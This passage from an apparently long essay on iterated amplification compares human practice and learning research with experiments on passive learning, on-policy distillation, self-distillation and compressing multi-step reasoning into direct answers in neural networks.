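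In another experiment by Kardas and O'Brien, 400 people watched the tablecloth video, but half of them saw a version cropped to hide the performer. They saw the dishes stay in place without seeing how he did it, which is close to X's position. Among people who could see the performer, 20 viewings raised their rating of how much they had learned from 2.2 to 3.0 out of 7. With the cropped version, the rating rose from 1.8 to 2.1, a difference that could easily be chance. These ratings show only how much people thought they had learned, because nobody tried the trick. Seeing the same result 20 times also gives a learner almost nothing new, whereas X trains on many different questions.

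The participants could have discovered their mistake by trying the task. Developers can test X in the same way when they know the right answers, as Christiano and colleagues did in their toy experiments. Otherwise, they can measure only how closely X matches the composite, and a close match could give them the same false confidence the participants had.

### Worked solutions and answer keys

School mathematics offers better evidence that people can learn from steps they didn't work out. John Sweller and Graham Cooper (1985) gave some algebra students worked examples, which show every line of a solution, and a similar problem to solve after each one. Other students had to solve all the problems themselves. The students with worked examples learned in less time and then solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors, but they had no such advantage on problems with a different structure.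 Sweller's explanation is that beginners searching for every step have little attention left for noticing what the solutions have in common.

Some people learn more from a worked example than others. Lombrozo's *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* describes a study in which Michelene Chi and colleagues found that good students spent more time than poor students explaining the text and examples to themselves. This could just mean that better students find explaining easier, but in later experiments, students who were prompted to explain learned more, especially about problems that went beyond what they had studied. So good readers still do quite a lot of work, because they work out why each step is there even though they didn't find the steps themselves.

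Together with the algebra experiments, this suggests that seeing the steps matters more than finding them oneself. The formal results on parity also support this, since a network that couldn't learn the puzzle from answers alone learned it easily when it was shown the steps. X trains without seeing those steps, which seems a more serious handicap than not having carried them out.

X might be able to learn from the composite's steps without writing them out later. Lombrozo describes an experiment on artificial agents that learned to predict either solutions alone or solutions together with explanations. The agents that predicted explanations did better on tasks involving relations and causes. They also did better than agents that received the explanations as input, so the benefit came from producing the explanations. X could similarly predict the composite's steps as an extra exercise during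 training and still give direct answers in use. The experiment doesn't show whether this would work for long chains of steps.

In people, then, the difference between doing and not doing is one of degree. A pianist practising a passage does all the work, a student explaining a worked example to herself does a good part of it, and someone watching the cropped tablecloth video does hardly any. X is most like a student whose book of problems has answers at the back but no worked solutions. The student tries a problem, looks up the answer, and changes something if the attempt was wrong. This can be enough if the student was already close, but a student who doesn't know where to begin learns very little from seeing the answer.

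The order of the problems can help such a student, because someone who has just learned to solve the easier ones is more likely to come close on the next. X gets the same help as long as the training questions include the subquestions. X can also go through far more problems than any student. But a student with a wrong answer can reread their working, try a completely different method, or ask what answer they would expect if the numbers were simpler, and gradient descent can't do any of these things.

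None of these human experiments gave people thousands of problems with only the answers, so we can't use them to estimate how much a person would learn from X's kind of training. We also can't use them to estimate how much a network would gain from seeing the steps. A student who reads "divide both sides by 3" already knows how to divide and has years of experience following instructions. The worked example relies on that knowledge and experience, so we can't apply an effect size measured in such students to a network that starts from random weights.

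### Learning without new information

The composite can draw only on the knowledge already in X and whatever H contributes. Amplification therefore depends on getting new answers from existing knowledge, which is also how people often learn.

Lombrozo gives the example of someone who knows that today is Wednesday and that a campus car park is off limits on Wednesdays, but hasn't realised that they shouldn't park there today. Once they put the two facts together, they can act on the conclusion. She argues that thinking makes knowledge accessible in a form that other mental processes can use, much as rewriting a Roman numeral in ordinary digits makes it easier to see whether the number is even. Distillation does something similar for X, because the next composite can use X's new answers as single steps.

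Mental practice, in which people imagine performing a task without moving, also improves later performance. Driskell, Copper and Moran (1994) combined many experiments and found that it helped less than physical practice did, and that it helped most on tasks with a large mental component. So the benefit of practice doesn't come entirely from acting on the world and seeing what happens.

Thinking can also correct a mistake that conflicts with something else the person believes. Many people assume that a moving object carries a force inside it that gradually runs out. Lombrozo describes a study in which people worked through thought experiments that supported this idea and others that supported Newton's account. Afterwards they were less likely to answer based on the mistaken idea, presumably because they had noticed that their intuitions disagreed. In another study, people judged a series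 of arguments without being told that some were their own from earlier in the session. They rejected their own invalid arguments about two-thirds of the time, which is encouraging for a composite whose copies check each other's work, but they still accepted the other third.

Some mistakes don't conflict with anything the person knows. People often overestimate how well they understand a zip until they try to explain how it works. Kardas and O'Brien tested whether explaining would also correct overconfidence in visitors to a Chicago museum who had watched a video 20 times in which someone juggled bowling pins. One group spent a minute writing a detailed explanation of how the juggler did it. Another read the pins' weight (1.6 kilograms) and dimensions, and a third held the pins for a minute without juggling them. The third group's rating of how much it had learned from the video fell from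 3.1 to 2.2 out of 7, an effect size of 0.89, while the other two groups' ratings hardly moved. Trying to explain juggling apparently didn't show people the gap in their understanding, as it does with a zip, and knowing the pins' weight didn't have the same effect as holding them.

Lombrozo says that conclusions reached by thinking are reliable only to the extent that evolution, experience or design has made the thinker's habits of thought fit the world. Her example is a child who checks inside their shoes before putting them on because everyone else in the family does. Asked why, the child says they are looking for spiders. If that is the family's reason, the child has learned something true by explaining their own habit. But if the family lives somewhere without dangerous spiders and is shaking out sand, the child will find the explanation just as convincing. The child would have to ask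 someone or look in the shoes to find out. The composite has the same limitation when all its copies consistently make the same mistake.

### What people forget, and what they get back

People lose skills they don't use, but a network in storage keeps its abilities because its weights don't change. It loses abilities when developers train it on something else.

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 178 results from studies that tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. The table gives the average change between the two tests in standard deviations:

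| Time without practice | Number of results | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

The table shows that people can lose a lot of skill within a week. Arthur and colleagues concluded that people lose more skill the longer they go without practice, and reported a correlation of −0.51 between the interval and the change in performance. But that correlation depends almost entirely on the first row, which covers only 45 people. Recalculated without that row, it is about −0.07. The rows also come from different studies of different tasks, so they don't show how one skill fades over time.

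A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), found a clearer trend across 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. It estimates that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. At these rates, people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. A person who is out of practice may therefore still be fast after becoming inaccurate.

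Mental skills seem to fade more than physical ones. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical tasks. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, also found more decay on more cognitively demanding tasks. The two meta-analyses differ on whether people forget more on tasks with a definite beginning and end, such as a pre-flight check, or on continuous tasks, such as tracking a target. Answering questions is a cognitive task, so the human skills most like X's are probably among those people lose fastest.

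Disuse also weakens an advantage people have over networks, the ability to fall back on the slow method when the fast one fails. A person who has compiled a skill can do this only if they still remember the slow method, and they get no practice at it if they always use the fast one. Anderson describes people who had lost the slow method through disuse and could recall a telephone number only by dialling it.

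However, people who score poorly after a long break may still have some of the skill. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and found that he could relearn them faster than he had first learned them. Psychologists call this difference savings. It makes forgetting hard to measure, because people who get several attempts at a test may be relearning the skill by the second one. *Procedural skill retention and decay* recommends separating forgetting from relearning for this reason. Test conditions also affect scores. In the results collected by Arthur and colleagues, people lost 2.07 standard deviations when the second test took place under different conditions from the first, and 0.94 when the conditions were similar. This is weak evidence, because only four of the results, covering 98 people, came from tests under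 different conditions, but it fits the idea that some of what people seem to have forgotten is still in memory and harder to retrieve.

People can also improve between practice sessions. In some experiments, people who had learned to tap a sequence of keys tapped it faster after a night's sleep than at the end of practice. Researchers disagree about how much of this improvement comes from changes in memory during sleep and how much comes from being rested. Nothing equivalent strengthens X's old answers between training rounds, so whether X can still work out σ² after it has learned σ¹⁶ depends partly on whether the training questions still include σ².

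## Experiments on networks: learning from one's own attempts or another's

Held and Hein could not be sure that the kitten that rode paid as much attention as the one that walked. Researchers can avoid this problem with networks by building two identical learners and giving them exactly the same experience.

### One plays, the other trains on the record

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment with agents that learn Atari video games. Each agent's network takes in the screen and estimates how many points the agent will go on to win after each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally takes a random one. Training moves each estimate towards a target, which is the points the action won immediately plus the network's own estimate, slightly discounted,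 for the best action in the next position.

In each pair, only the active agent generated experience. The passive agent trained on the active agent's moves, in the same batches and the same order, and played only when the researchers tested it. The two networks differed only in their random starting weights.

Across 57 Atari games, the passive agents generally failed to learn from the same data their partners learned from. After 100 million steps, the two networks in a pair preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of positions on average, even though the positions came from their shared training data.

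The passive network may have played worse because of its targets, the numbers it was trained to match. Each network computed its targets from its own estimates, so a passive network that overvalued some action would pass the error on to other estimates. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore gave the passive network the active network's targets, so that both trained on the same positions and targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the gap in play shrank only a little, and the passive agents still failed in all but the easiest games, such as Pong.

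A second version of the experiment began with an agent that already played well. The researchers copied it, including its weights, then froze the original and trained the copy on the original's play. In most of the games they tried, the copy quickly got worse. In one variant, the copy only had to predict how many points would follow each of the original's moves. Its predictions improved, but its play collapsed when the researchers let it choose actions based on them.

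### Actions that the record hardly contains

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure to wrong guesses about actions the active agent rarely took. Suppose the record for some position contains 999 moves to the left and one to the right. Both networks learn that moving left is worth about 10 points, but for moving right they mostly extrapolate from other positions. If the passive network estimates that moving right is worth 11, it will move right every time in a test, and almost nothing in the record will correct it. An active network that makes the same mistake also moves right, wins perhaps 2 points, and lowers its estimate the next time it trains. This also explains why the copy played badly even though it predicted the original's usual moves well, since a single inflated estimate for an unusual move was enough to change what it did.

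Several other results fit this account. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent came closer to matching it. The game also sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, but this randomness made no substantial difference, presumably because it added few new choices to the record. Training the passive network more often on the same data made it worse, so it wasn't simply undertrained. A record longer than the usual million steps helped somewhat, but it mostly delayed the failure. In 2020, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi reported strong results from passive training on all 200 million steps of an agent's history. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the much larger record explains the difference.

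The most effective remedy was to train the passive agent on some of its own play. The gap shrank substantially when this made up 10 to 20 per cent of the training data, and disappeared when it made up half.

### From valuing actions to copying answers

X is trained to give the composite's answer, not to estimate how much each possible answer is worth. A network that assigns probabilities to answers can raise the probability of one only by lowering those of the others. So every example also affects the answers that the composite didn't give, whereas a record of moves to the left provides very little information about moving right.

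In a similar experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network to reproduce the active network's estimates for every action, including actions the active agent hadn't taken, a method they describe as a variant of distillation. The gap shrank greatly and closed completely in some games, but remained in others, probably because small differences in play lead to positions the active agent never reached.

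X's answers in the toy tasks are too short for such differences to build up, so the tandem experiments are only weak evidence that X would fail as the passive agents did. They are stronger evidence about H′ and about any version of X that writes long answers. X would also have to extrapolate if the training questions left out some kind of subquestion.

### A teacher that scores the student's own text

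A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the text, and the teacher model computes the probabilities it would have given to the next token at each point. The student then adjusts its probabilities towards the teacher's.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, tried this on T5, a family of language models small by today's standards. The teacher had about 3 billion weights and the students between 77 million and 800 million. Averaged over the student sizes, on-policy students improved more than students trained with the usual methods: 2.1 times as much at summarising, 1.7 times as much at translation, and 1.9 times as much at school mathematics. In summarising, a student that practised on 5 per cent of the articles,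 without reference summaries, did better than students trained with the usual methods on all the articles and their summaries.

On the mathematics problems, the student networks did best when they trained only on their own solutions. Mixing in a fixed set of worked solutions made the results worse. However, all the students had already had ordinary training on worked solutions, because a teacher can give little useful feedback on incoherent text.

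Two years later, developers were using the method on much stronger models. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts when the final answer is right. Both runs started from a model already trained by off-policy distillation. The scores below are percentages on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reprinted them in October 2025.

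| | No further training | With reinforcement learning | With on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | not reported | 17,920 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on both tests with a tenth of the computing, partly because the teacher scores every token the student writes, while reinforcement learning gives a single score to a solution of several thousand tokens.

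These hours don't include training a good teacher. Qwen's largest model improved from 70.1 to 85.1 on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Smaller models can then learn from such a model with little compute. Iterated amplification has no stronger model to start from, so the composite has to be the better teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. Its score for each token the student wrote was

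log p(student) − log p(teacher),

where the two terms are the probabilities that student and teacher gave to that token. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher only 0.05, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. If they agree, it is zero.

One of the company's examples is a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and missed that the ice melts. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from what the student had already written. So this kind of score can locate the step where an attempt went wrong, but a low penalty on the final answer doesn't mean it is right.

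Off-policy training on 400,000 prompts brought the student to 60 per cent on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70 per cent with about 77,000 prompts. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that off-policy training would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70 per cent. By that estimate, on-policy distillation takes a ninth of the computing if the teacher's solutions already exist, and about a thirtieth if they have to be generated. These figures are rough because they extend a trend line from 400,000 prompts to 2 million.

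In another of its experiments, reinforcement learning took 70 updates to improve a model. On-policy distillation then transferred the improvement to a fresh copy of the original model in fewer than 10. The company's explanation is that most of the effort in reinforcement learning goes into searching for a good strategy, and that a student can quickly copy a strategy already found. In iterated amplification, the composite similarly finds the answers and X learns them. But the student in this experiment copied a model of its own size that wrote out its reasoning, which is much easier than learning to give the result of a composite's work directly.

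### Students that only had the record

Training a language model on another model's reasoning works very well, so passive learning isn't as hopeless for language models as it was for the Atari agents. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, used its reasoning model R1 to write solutions to 800,000 prompts and trained smaller models on them. Thinking Machines Lab reports that one with 7 billion weights scored 55.5 per cent on AIME 2024 and one with 14 billion scored 69.7 per cent. A later 8-billion-weight model, which learned from an updated R1, reached 86 per cent. That is higher than the on-policy result in the Qwen comparison, but the teachers were different, so the scores don't show which method is better.

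Two things probably explain these students' success. They had already learned from an enormous amount of text, so they had far less to extrapolate than an Atari network that starts from random weights. They also trained on complete reasoning, including the teacher's false starts and the places where it corrected a mistake. An expert's record usually lacks the situations a weaker student gets into, but a record of long reasoning contains quite a few of them. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that reasoning models, including one distilled from R1, corrected themselves much more often than ordinary language models. X gets only final answers, so it would miss the false starts and corrections.

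Developers now often use the two methods in sequence. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an off-policy phase that gives small models basic reasoning abilities, followed by an on-policy phase in which the teacher scores the small models' responses. This order makes sense if a student has to get close enough to the teacher before its attempts are worth correcting.

Training on one's own text is not enough to count as practice. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a Qwen model on a set of answers the model had already generated, it became worse at following instructions. The company suggests that each batch is slightly unrepresentative of the model's output, so training on it changes the model, and the remaining answers no longer quite match what the model would write. This is the nearest parallel in language models to the copied Atari agent that declined while training on its own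 earlier play. In on-policy distillation, by contrast, the student keeps writing new attempts and the teacher stays fixed.

### When the teacher has seen the solution

A model can also act as its own teacher if the teaching copy gets extra information, such as a worked solution. In on-policy self-distillation, the student attempts a problem without the solution, and a copy that has the solution scores each token of the attempt. This looks promising for iterated amplification, where the teacher is also made of copies of the student and has the answers to subquestions as extra information.

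It went badly for models that reason at length. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tried it on five of them and measured average accuracy over three mathematics competitions, with 16 attempts at each problem. All five got worse, by between 0.8 and 6.4 percentage points. For the smallest model, they also tried a larger teacher, with and without the solution:

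| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 37.2 |
| Larger teacher, without the solution | 39.2 |
| Larger teacher, with the solution | 35.0 |
| Same model as teacher, with the solution | 30.8 |

The same student improved by 2 points when the larger teacher saw only what the student saw, so on-policy training itself wasn't the problem. Giving that teacher the solution as well made the student about 2 points worse than before training. Giving a teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the full solution.

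The harm appeared mainly when the models were allowed many tokens per attempt. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the retrained models did about as well as before or better. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they wrote shorter solutions and lost the advantage that longer reasoning had given them.

Kaur and colleagues think the teacher made students less likely to reconsider. A model given the solution has little need for words like "wait" or "maybe", so it assigns them a low probability even where the student needs them. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the teacher with the solution gave the word "but" a probability roughly 330,000 times lower than the student did. After training with this kind of teacher, the smallest model wrote "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens, down from 3.9. With a teacher that lacked the solution, the rate was almost unchanged at 3.8.

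The researchers caution that this doesn't prove that losing these words caused the drop in accuracy. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* tests this more directly by training models on 800 of their own solutions, written with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. The accuracy of a 7-billion-weight model distilled from R1 fell from 50 to 30 per cent on AIME 2024. Some of that drop may come from training on a fixed set of the model's own text, which did harm in the Thinking Machines Lab experiment even though nothing had been removed from the text.

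Distillation of this kind can also make errors harder to find. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) warns that a model that has learned to express less uncertainty may give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. If X stopped expressing uncertainty, H would have less information for deciding which subanswers to check.

A student's own attempts may also be too poor to learn from. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, taught four models to use software tools and answer science questions. Averaged over these tasks, on-policy self-distillation did worse than ordinary training on correct responses for all four. One Llama model started at 48.0 per cent and ended at 41.4 after self-distillation, compared with 70.5 after ordinary training. The best results came from a method in which the student made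 no attempts. A copy of the model that had seen the correct response gave probabilities for each token in that response, and the student learned those probabilities, which took the Llama model to 71.1. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a student's early attempts in an unfamiliar subject are often wrong, and that a teacher's scores on wrong text are unreliable.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for on-policy distillation to succeed. The student and teacher should have compatible thinking patterns, and the teacher must have capabilities that are new to the student. A composite made of copies of X has a good chance of meeting the first condition, but it meets the second only if splitting the question produces better answers than X gives alone.

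### Letting the student answer first

Iterated amplification could borrow from these methods by reversing its usual order, so that X answers first, the composite corrects the answer, and X trains on the correction. Agarwal and colleagues treat the teacher in on-policy distillation as an "interactive expert" that responds to whatever the student does, and the composite could play that role.

For short answers, the change makes almost no difference. If X's answer puts an item in place 12 and the composite's answer puts it in place 31, X trains on 31 whether or not it attempted the question first. The first attempt could still help developers decide where to spend the composite's time, for example on questions where X's answers differ across several attempts.

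The order matters more for long answers. In the example of the two designs for a city's public transport, X might have to write a page comparing them. Training could then go as follows:

1. X writes a complete draft with its current weights.
2. H goes through the draft with copies of X, checking one claim at a time. Does the first design really cost less? Does the next claim follow?
3. At the first claim that fails, the composite writes what should have come there. It also writes a sentence that would recover from the mistake once X has made it.
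4. X trains to write the right claim after its own opening, and the recovery after its own mistake.
5. The retrained X writes a new draft, so that the next corrections address the mistakes it makes now.

H has to keep comparing the draft with the original question. If H checked only whether each sentence followed from the last, H could approve a wrong conclusion, as the teacher did with the ice cubes.

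The composite would need much more computation than the teachers in the experiments. A teacher network can score a whole solution in one pass, whereas the composite may have to answer several subquestions about each claim. It also produces answers rather than probabilities, so X would get a correction about once a sentence instead of a score for every token. The results of Zhu and colleagues suggest first training X on the composite's answers in the ordinary way, until X's drafts are good enough to correct.

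Kaur and colleagues' results also suggest that, if X reasons in writing, H could check the steps before working out the full answer, so that the composite doesn't treat X's useful doubts as unnecessary. But H may then miss mistakes that are obvious to someone who knows the answer.

With these changes, X would practise more like a pianist, making its own attempts and getting help with the parts it currently gets wrong. It still wouldn't carry out the checks or choose what to check, so it might learn to avoid the errors H has already caught without learning how H found them. H′ could learn the checking, and the same method might suit H′ even better, because a human could step in when H′ asks a poor subquestion and show it how to continue. That would take some of the human time that H′ is meant to save.

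When the passive Atari agents played for themselves, an action they had overvalued earned them fewer points than they expected. The composite would give X only the judgement of H and other copies of X, so a mistake they all share, such as believing that trams are cheaper to run than buses, could stay in the draft.

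## Experiments on networks: turning many reasoning steps into one direct answer

The students that scored well on competition mathematics in the previous section wrote out their reasoning, but X has to answer without writing any. Yu and colleagues tested how much performance a model loses by answering directly, using Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. They trained the model on answers it had reached by a slow method, without giving it the correct ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for the judging task, where it gives agreement with human judges.

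| Task | Direct answer before training | Slow method | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Keeping track of coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Trivia with a misleading hint | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Judging which of two responses is better | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| School mathematics | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

On three of the five tasks the student beat its teacher, and on mathematics it learned nothing.

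### How a student can beat its teacher

In the last-letter task, the right response to "Edgar Bob" is "rb". In the slow method, the model rephrases the question and then answers the rephrased version. Yu and colleagues had it do this eight times for each of 200 training questions, and kept an answer only if it won a majority vote. If the model gets "rb" five times and makes three different mistakes, the vote removes all three mistakes. So the answers the student trained on were right more often than the slow method's 44.5 per cent.

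Without the vote, the student still reached 87.5 per cent, although roughly half of its training answers were probably wrong. The right answers all follow one rule, so a network that adjusts to all the examples together learns that rule. Random mistakes have no pattern to learn and largely cancel out.

The slow method also contributed less to the student's improvement than it appears to in the table. When Yu and colleagues skipped the rephrasing and trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, its score rose from 30.0 to 69.5 per cent. More than half of the improvement therefore came from filtering and training alone. The successful run took only three updates, hardly enough to teach a network a new calculation. Llama-2 could probably pick out last letters already, and training made it do so reliably.

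Rephrasing mattered more for the coin flips, where training on filtered direct answers made no useful difference (54.5 per cent). But the rephrasing may have supplied a simple clarification, since adding "Flip means reverse" to the question raised the untrained model's score from 56.1 to 66.8 per cent.

The trivia questions came with a user's wrong guess, such as that Roald Dahl was the father of Christopher Robin. The slow method rewrites the question without the guess before answering it. On 50 questions without a guess, this rewriting lowered accuracy from 73.8 to 69.3 per cent, presumably because it sometimes removed something useful. The student scored 78.6 per cent on those questions, so it learned to ignore bad hints without the loss of accuracy that rewriting caused.

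### A small tree of subquestions

The judging task comes closest to iterated amplification. Its slow method, Branch-Solve-Merge, has the model list up to five criteria for comparing two chatbot responses, score both on each criterion separately, and combine the scores into a verdict. One model does all of this in separate calls, much as H's copies of X would.

Yu and colleagues ran the method twice on each of 19,672 pairs of responses, swapping the order the second time. They kept a pair only if the same response won both times. Suppose a judge is right 70 per cent of the time and makes its mistakes independently. It will be right twice on 49 per cent of pairs and wrong twice on 9 per cent, so about 84 per cent of the verdicts on the kept pairs will be right. If its mistakes aren't independent, for example because it always picks the longer response, the filter won't remove them.

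After training, the model agreed with people 9 percentage points more often than when it used the slow method, and its average output fell from about 2,118 tokens to 4. Swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 12.2 per cent of pairs, down from 30.4 per cent. On MT-bench, a set of chatbot comparisons it hadn't trained on, it agreed with human experts 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 68.1 per cent for GPT-4 answering directly and 73.8 per cent for GPT-4 with written reasoning.

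Branch-Solve-Merge generates a lot of text, but few of its steps depend on others. The model can score accuracy without first scoring clarity, so a network can evaluate both in the same layers. Yu and colleagues also trained a student to write out the combined scores before its verdict. The student trained only on the verdict did better in seven of MT-bench's eight categories, though sometimes only slightly. Discarding the intermediate work, as Christiano and colleagues do, did not hurt performance here.

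### Why school mathematics failed

For mathematics, Yu and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The model solved each problem ten times with a chain of thought, and a vote chose the answer. The student trained on the resulting 7,461 pairs for 5,000 updates. Voting over ten attempts raised the teacher's accuracy from 52.8 to 59.4 per cent, but the student's only from 7.1 to 7.4 per cent.

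Wrong training answers are part of the explanation, since only 56.8 per cent of the answers that won the vote were correct. These mistakes were also more consistent than those in the last-letter task, because a wrong answer wins a vote only if the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. But in the last-letter task, a student did learn from data about as inaccurate as this.

The number of examples matters too. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, on the answers to about 378,000 problems, and it reached 38 per cent on GSM8K. With the reasoning steps, the same model reached 68 per cent. Thousands more examples may improve direct answers considerably but still leave them much less accurate than answers reached with the steps.

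Most of that gap probably comes from the problems themselves. A shopping problem may require a total, then a discount on the total, then the change from a banknote, and the next problem will need different operations in a different order. A student who gets 17 when the answer is 14 can't tell which operation went wrong. This is a milder form of the difficulty networks have with parity.

### Removing the steps a few at a time

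Deng and colleagues wanted a network to learn from written reasoning steps but answer without them. To multiply 12 by 34, their model first learned to write 48 + 360 and then 408, with each number's digits in reverse order. They then deleted the first part of this working from the training data, so the model had to produce the rest without it. Once it had adjusted, they deleted a little more, and continued until only the answer remained.

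GPT-2 Small, with 117 million weights, learned in this way to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99 per cent accuracy. The written working for such a problem takes 246 tokens. When the same network was trained only on answers, it got 29 per cent of four-digit problems right and 0 per cent of nine-digit ones. Both versions answer directly when in use, so the network had the capacity for a method that training on answers alone didn't produce.

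Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Anderson's account of practice, in which the learner also starts with a procedure that works and gradually shortens it. The pace mattered for the network as well. In a test with seven-digit numbers, removing 16 tokens at a time worked less well than removing eight. Removing the reasoning from the end instead of the beginning also made the results worse.

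*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used an earlier and somewhat more complicated method, training a network to imitate the internal states of a teacher network that was writing out its steps. The paper compared direct answers to the way people who know a concept well skip the explicit reasoning. With this method, GPT-2 Small reached 97 per cent on four-digit multiplication, but only 10 per cent on five-digit multiplication. *SIM-CoT* (2025) supervises each hidden step instead of only the answer, and reports that this makes training more stable.

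Gradual removal helped less with GSM8K:

| Training | GPT-2 Small | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 13% | 38% |
| Steps gradually removed | 30% | 51% |
| Steps kept | 41% | 68% |

The written working for these word problems is only about 24 tokens long, a tenth of the working for nine-digit multiplication, so length is a poor guide to what a network can compress. Multiplication follows the same procedure every time, and a network can calculate many of the partial products in parallel. The network also writes the product one digit at a time, starting with the units, so it can use each digit to work out the next. The answer to a word problem is typically two tokens, so the network has almost no earlier output to build on.

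Even in multiplication, GPT-2 Small needed some of its working when the numbers had 11 digits. With part of the working removed, it was right more than 70 per cent of the time and ran four times as fast as with the full working. Developers using iterated amplification could try the same compromise. They already store transcripts to train H′, so they could first train X to write out the subquestions and subanswers, then train it to leave out more and more of them, stopping when its accuracy begins to fall.

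### Combining two facts

A network can fail at even two steps of reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. It then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

For 450 pairs of facts, the training data also included the combined question, answered both with and without the intermediate step. For another 243 pairs, it included only the separate facts. All four models could recall each of these facts, and they did well on the combined questions if they could first write the spouse's name. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance.

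The 450 combined answers resemble the composite's outputs, since each gives the result of two look-ups. Training on them didn't teach the models to do the same two look-ups without writing them out when asked about other people.

One possible cause is which layers a network stores its facts in. If it stores Hay's birthplace in an early layer and Russ's marriage in a later one, by the time it has identified Hay, it has already passed the layer that holds the birthplace. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50 per cent. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training different layers on different facts. That didn't help, and neither did an extra training signal that encouraged the network to represent the spouse's name halfway through.

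The models did succeed when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the question itself. They also often succeeded when they already knew one of the facts. After learning that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Tests that use only real facts are harder to interpret. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have read texts that mention both Johansson and the United States, and guess correctly without working out the year. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions where this might have happened.

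In the shuffling task, X receives the whole shuffle with the question, one of the conditions under which the models succeeded. In other subjects, X would have to use something it learned in an earlier round. That knowledge would be more like the fact about Russ than the fact about Python, and X might fail to use it in a direct answer. The composite can use it because the intermediate answer passes through H in writing. So people may have to ask the composite about each useful combination of new facts, and train X on the answers, before X can give them directly.

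### How long a chain a network can find by itself

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps a model can carry out without writing them out when it is trained only on final answers. In the puzzle, several paths of equal length lead away from a starting point. The model gets all the links and the far end of one path, and has to name the first point after the start on that path. Nothing near the start shows which path is right, so the model has to trace the links. Each training run used paths of a single length.

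A small transformer trained from random weights managed paths of three steps but failed at four, even with extra layers. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five steps after training. GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model that OpenAI doesn't offer training for, managed seven with a few examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous, because a model passed a given length if it did detectably better than guessing, even if it made many mistakes. Newer models may manage longer paths, though GPT-4o managed only two more steps than the small transformer.

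When models could write down their steps, they learned to solve 20-step puzzles in 20 updates, so the difficulty lies in solving them without writing the steps down. Finding a method for doing this is also harder than using one. Language models trained on five-step paths could solve some paths of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on paths of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing.

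Xu and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Saparov and colleagues (2025), in which even small transformers learned to trace at least 15 steps without writing them out when the training data mixed short and long paths. Networks apparently do build on small questions in path-finding, where every step repeats the same operation. The theorems on hidden steps had not settled whether they would.

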